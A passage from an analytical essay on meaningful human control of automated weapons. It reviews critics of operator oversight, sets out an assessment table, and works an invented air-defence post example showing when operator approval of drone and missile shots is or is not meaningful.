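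The operator also has the latest information, which earlier participants lack. A designer can't know that a medical helicopter has just taken off. If the design assumes that the operator will notice the helicopter, the operator's performance is the right thing to test. If nobody at the console could notice it, someone has to prevent the danger earlier, perhaps by closing the airspace.

### Whether the operator's judgment is still independent

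Other critics doubt that a person and a machine are separate enough for one to control the other. The political theorist Elke Schwarz argues that working inside a technological system shapes how people perceive, reason and act morally. An analyst who spends a year with software that rates how suspicious people are from 0 to 100 may start to think of suspicion as a number. If so, the analyst's agreement with a score reveals little, because the software has already changed what the analyst looks for.

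Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts's study of air defence systems found that militaries automated these systems step by step over decades, and operators' roles shrank until they often had neither the understanding nor the time for real control. Because the change was gradual, states came to treat the diminished role as normal. On this view, a standard of "appropriate" judgment tends to mean whatever crews already do.

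To detect some of these changes, an assessor can have analysts who use the software judge a sample of cases before they see its output, then compare their reasons with those of analysts who have never used it. If the software's users no longer mention evidence that it ignores, their judgment has narrowed. But the comparison can't show which group judges better, and both may have learned from the same institution. Even if the philosophical objection is never settled, a unit should fix its thresholds before a new system arrives, because afterwards people will be tempted to set them at whatever level the crew reaches.

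### When the machine is more accurate

As the earlier arithmetic showed, a person who must approve every attack can make the results of a very accurate system worse. Eric Talbot Jensen's *The (Erroneous) Requirement for Human Judgment (and Error) in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2020), published in *International Law Studies*, concludes that the law does not currently require a human decision to select and engage each target, and that insisting on one could preserve human error.

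The common argument that only people can weigh civilian harm against military advantage is persuasive for a strike on a house, but much less so for shooting down a missile about to hit a ship.

A better reply is that someone has to establish that the machine is more accurate where it will be used. Accuracy measured on one range, with one mix of aircraft, may not hold at another site, as happened with the Patriot batteries, which operated among thousands of friendly flights. The person who accepts the test results, sets the limits and switches the weapon on makes the judgment that the operator no longer makes. Where the evidence is good, Jensen's argument justifies dropping human approval of each shot, but someone still has to examine that evidence.

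### Building the assessment

This suggests that an assessor should first identify, for each kind of attack, the last person with enough information, time and authority to prevent a wrong one. If that person is the operator, the assessor tests the operator. If it is the commander who switches the weapon on, the assessor tests the commander's knowledge and the limits on the weapon. If there is no such person, human control isn't meaningful, even if many people signed off on the attack.

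The table turns Article 36's elements, Kwik's facets and the measures in the UN drafts into checks.

| Requirement | Observable condition | Measure | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the system | Operators know its common mistakes | Question them separately and compare answers with test records | The only answer is "it's reliable" |
| Knowledge of the situation | They know what is happening beyond the alerts | Freeze an exercise and ask | They can describe only what the software flagged |
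| Independent information | They can reach evidence the software did not produce | Trace recent approvals to their sources | The second source repeats the first |
| Time | A full check fits before the deadline | Time a busy crew, then multiply by the peak load | Approvals get faster as alerts increase |
| Discernment | They approve right recommendations and refuse wrong ones | Commission and rejection rates with planted errors | They accept most planted errors |
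| Power to refuse | Anyone at the console can stop an attack | Order a test abort and look up past refusals | Nobody has ever refused |
| Limits on use | Someone set the targets, area, duration and number of shots for this site | Compare orders with logs | The weapon ran past its limits |
| Predictability | Tests cover local traffic and weather | Calculate the highest error rate the tests can't rule out | The accuracy figure comes from elsewhere |
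| Accountability | Each decision has a named owner who knew what it depended on | Ask who would answer for a particular wrong shot | Two people name each other |

An assessor should not average the rows, because a strength in one may not make up for a weakness in another. For example, an operator needs both a second source of information and enough time to consult it. A weakness at the operator's console can be acceptable only if someone earlier in the process has removed the danger it would create.

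### An invented air-defence post

Suppose a coastal post defends a fuel depot against drones and cruise missiles. It has eight operators, two at the consoles at any time, and a commander on each shift. Software classifies an approaching object at 15 kilometres, and the last safe moment to fire is when the object is 3 kilometres away. A drone flying at 50 metres per second covers those 12 kilometres in 240 seconds, and a missile flying at 250 metres per second covers them in 48 seconds. A medical helicopter from a nearby hospital flies at about the same speed as a drone.

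Operators must approve each shot at a drone. Against missiles, the commander can switch on an automatic mode that fires unless someone stops it. The assessor tests busy operators with unannounced alerts and finds that they need up to 70 seconds to notice an alert, compare the track with the camera and the flight schedule, and decide.

Two operators can complete six checks in 240 seconds, three each. That is plenty in a quiet hour, but in recent raids 12 drones came at once. According to the logs of five raids, crews approved 59 of 60 recommendations, typically after 9 seconds.

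The assessor then tests operators on 400 alerts at each pace, 20 of them with wrong labels. The unit's commander and legal adviser agreed beforehand that operators must not accept more than a quarter of the wrong labels.

| | Drones, quiet hour | Drones, raid | Missiles, automatic mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | 240 seconds | 240 seconds for all 12 | 48 seconds |
| Time needed at the consoles | 70 seconds | 420 seconds for each operator | 70 seconds |
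| Wrong labels accepted | 3 of 20 (15%) | 13 of 20 (65%) | Nobody approves |
| Right labels rejected | 11 of 380 (3%) | 4 of 380 (1%) | Nobody approves |
| Last person able to prevent a wrong shot | The operator | For half the drones, nobody | The commander, before switching on |
| Verdict | Probably meaningful | Not meaningful | Meaningful if the time limit holds |

The quiet-hour result is only probable, because it rests on just 20 wrong labels. The true acceptance rate could be as high as 38%, and the unit would need about 80 wrong labels to show that an observed rate of 15% reflects a true rate below 25%. The raid result is clear even with 20, since the true rate is unlikely to be below 41%. Operators also became worse at telling wrong labels from right ones during the raid, with sensitivity falling from about 2.9 to 1.9, so ordering them to be more sceptical would not be enough.

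If 5% of labels are wrong in service too, ten raids of 12 drones would produce six wrong labels. Crews would approve one of them at the quiet rate but about four at the raid rate, and one of those four could be the helicopter.

Strict limits on the automatic mode make a wrong shot unlikely, even though its 48-second veto is too short for a 70-second check. The commander switches the mode on only after another radar has warned of missiles. The system then fires only at objects faster than 200 metres per second, which rules out helicopters, and only within a sector over the sea that is closed to other aircraft. Each activation is limited to 30 minutes and six shots. When the assessor replays the tracks of 1,500 friendly jets, including some with their transponders off, none triggers a shot. The true rate of wrong shots could still be as high as 1 in 500 jets. If two jets a year stray into the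 sector while the mode is on, the chance of a wrong shot is at most about 0.4% a year.

That estimate depends on the 30-minute limit, which crews exceeded in 2 of 14 logged activations. In one of them, the mode stayed on for three hours, which made a jet six times as likely to stray into the sector while the weapon was active as it would have been in 30 minutes. The post needs a timer that switches the mode off unless the commander renews it.

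The other standards would lead to different judgments. Sharkey's scale ranks approval during a raid above the missile veto, although people have better control of the missiles. The raid approvals satisfy Article 36's requirement of a positive action, but the automatic mode satisfies it only if switching the weapon on counts as starting the attack. Anyone who thinks a person must decide on each target would reject the automatic mode whatever its error rate, so test results could not settle that disagreement.

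For the drones, the post could double its operators to four, but they would have no time for anything else during a raid. A cheaper change is to show the helicopter's position on the console. If that cut each check to 35 seconds, each operator could complete six checks, and two operators could just cover a raid of 12. Until the display works, the commander should agree with the hospital to keep the helicopter away during raids. Once it works, the unit has to repeat the test at raid pace. If operators still accept more than a quarter of the wrong labels, the post should stop describing its drone shots as human-approved and put them under the same conditions as the missiles: closed airspace, a time limit, and a commander who is accountable for switching the weapon on.
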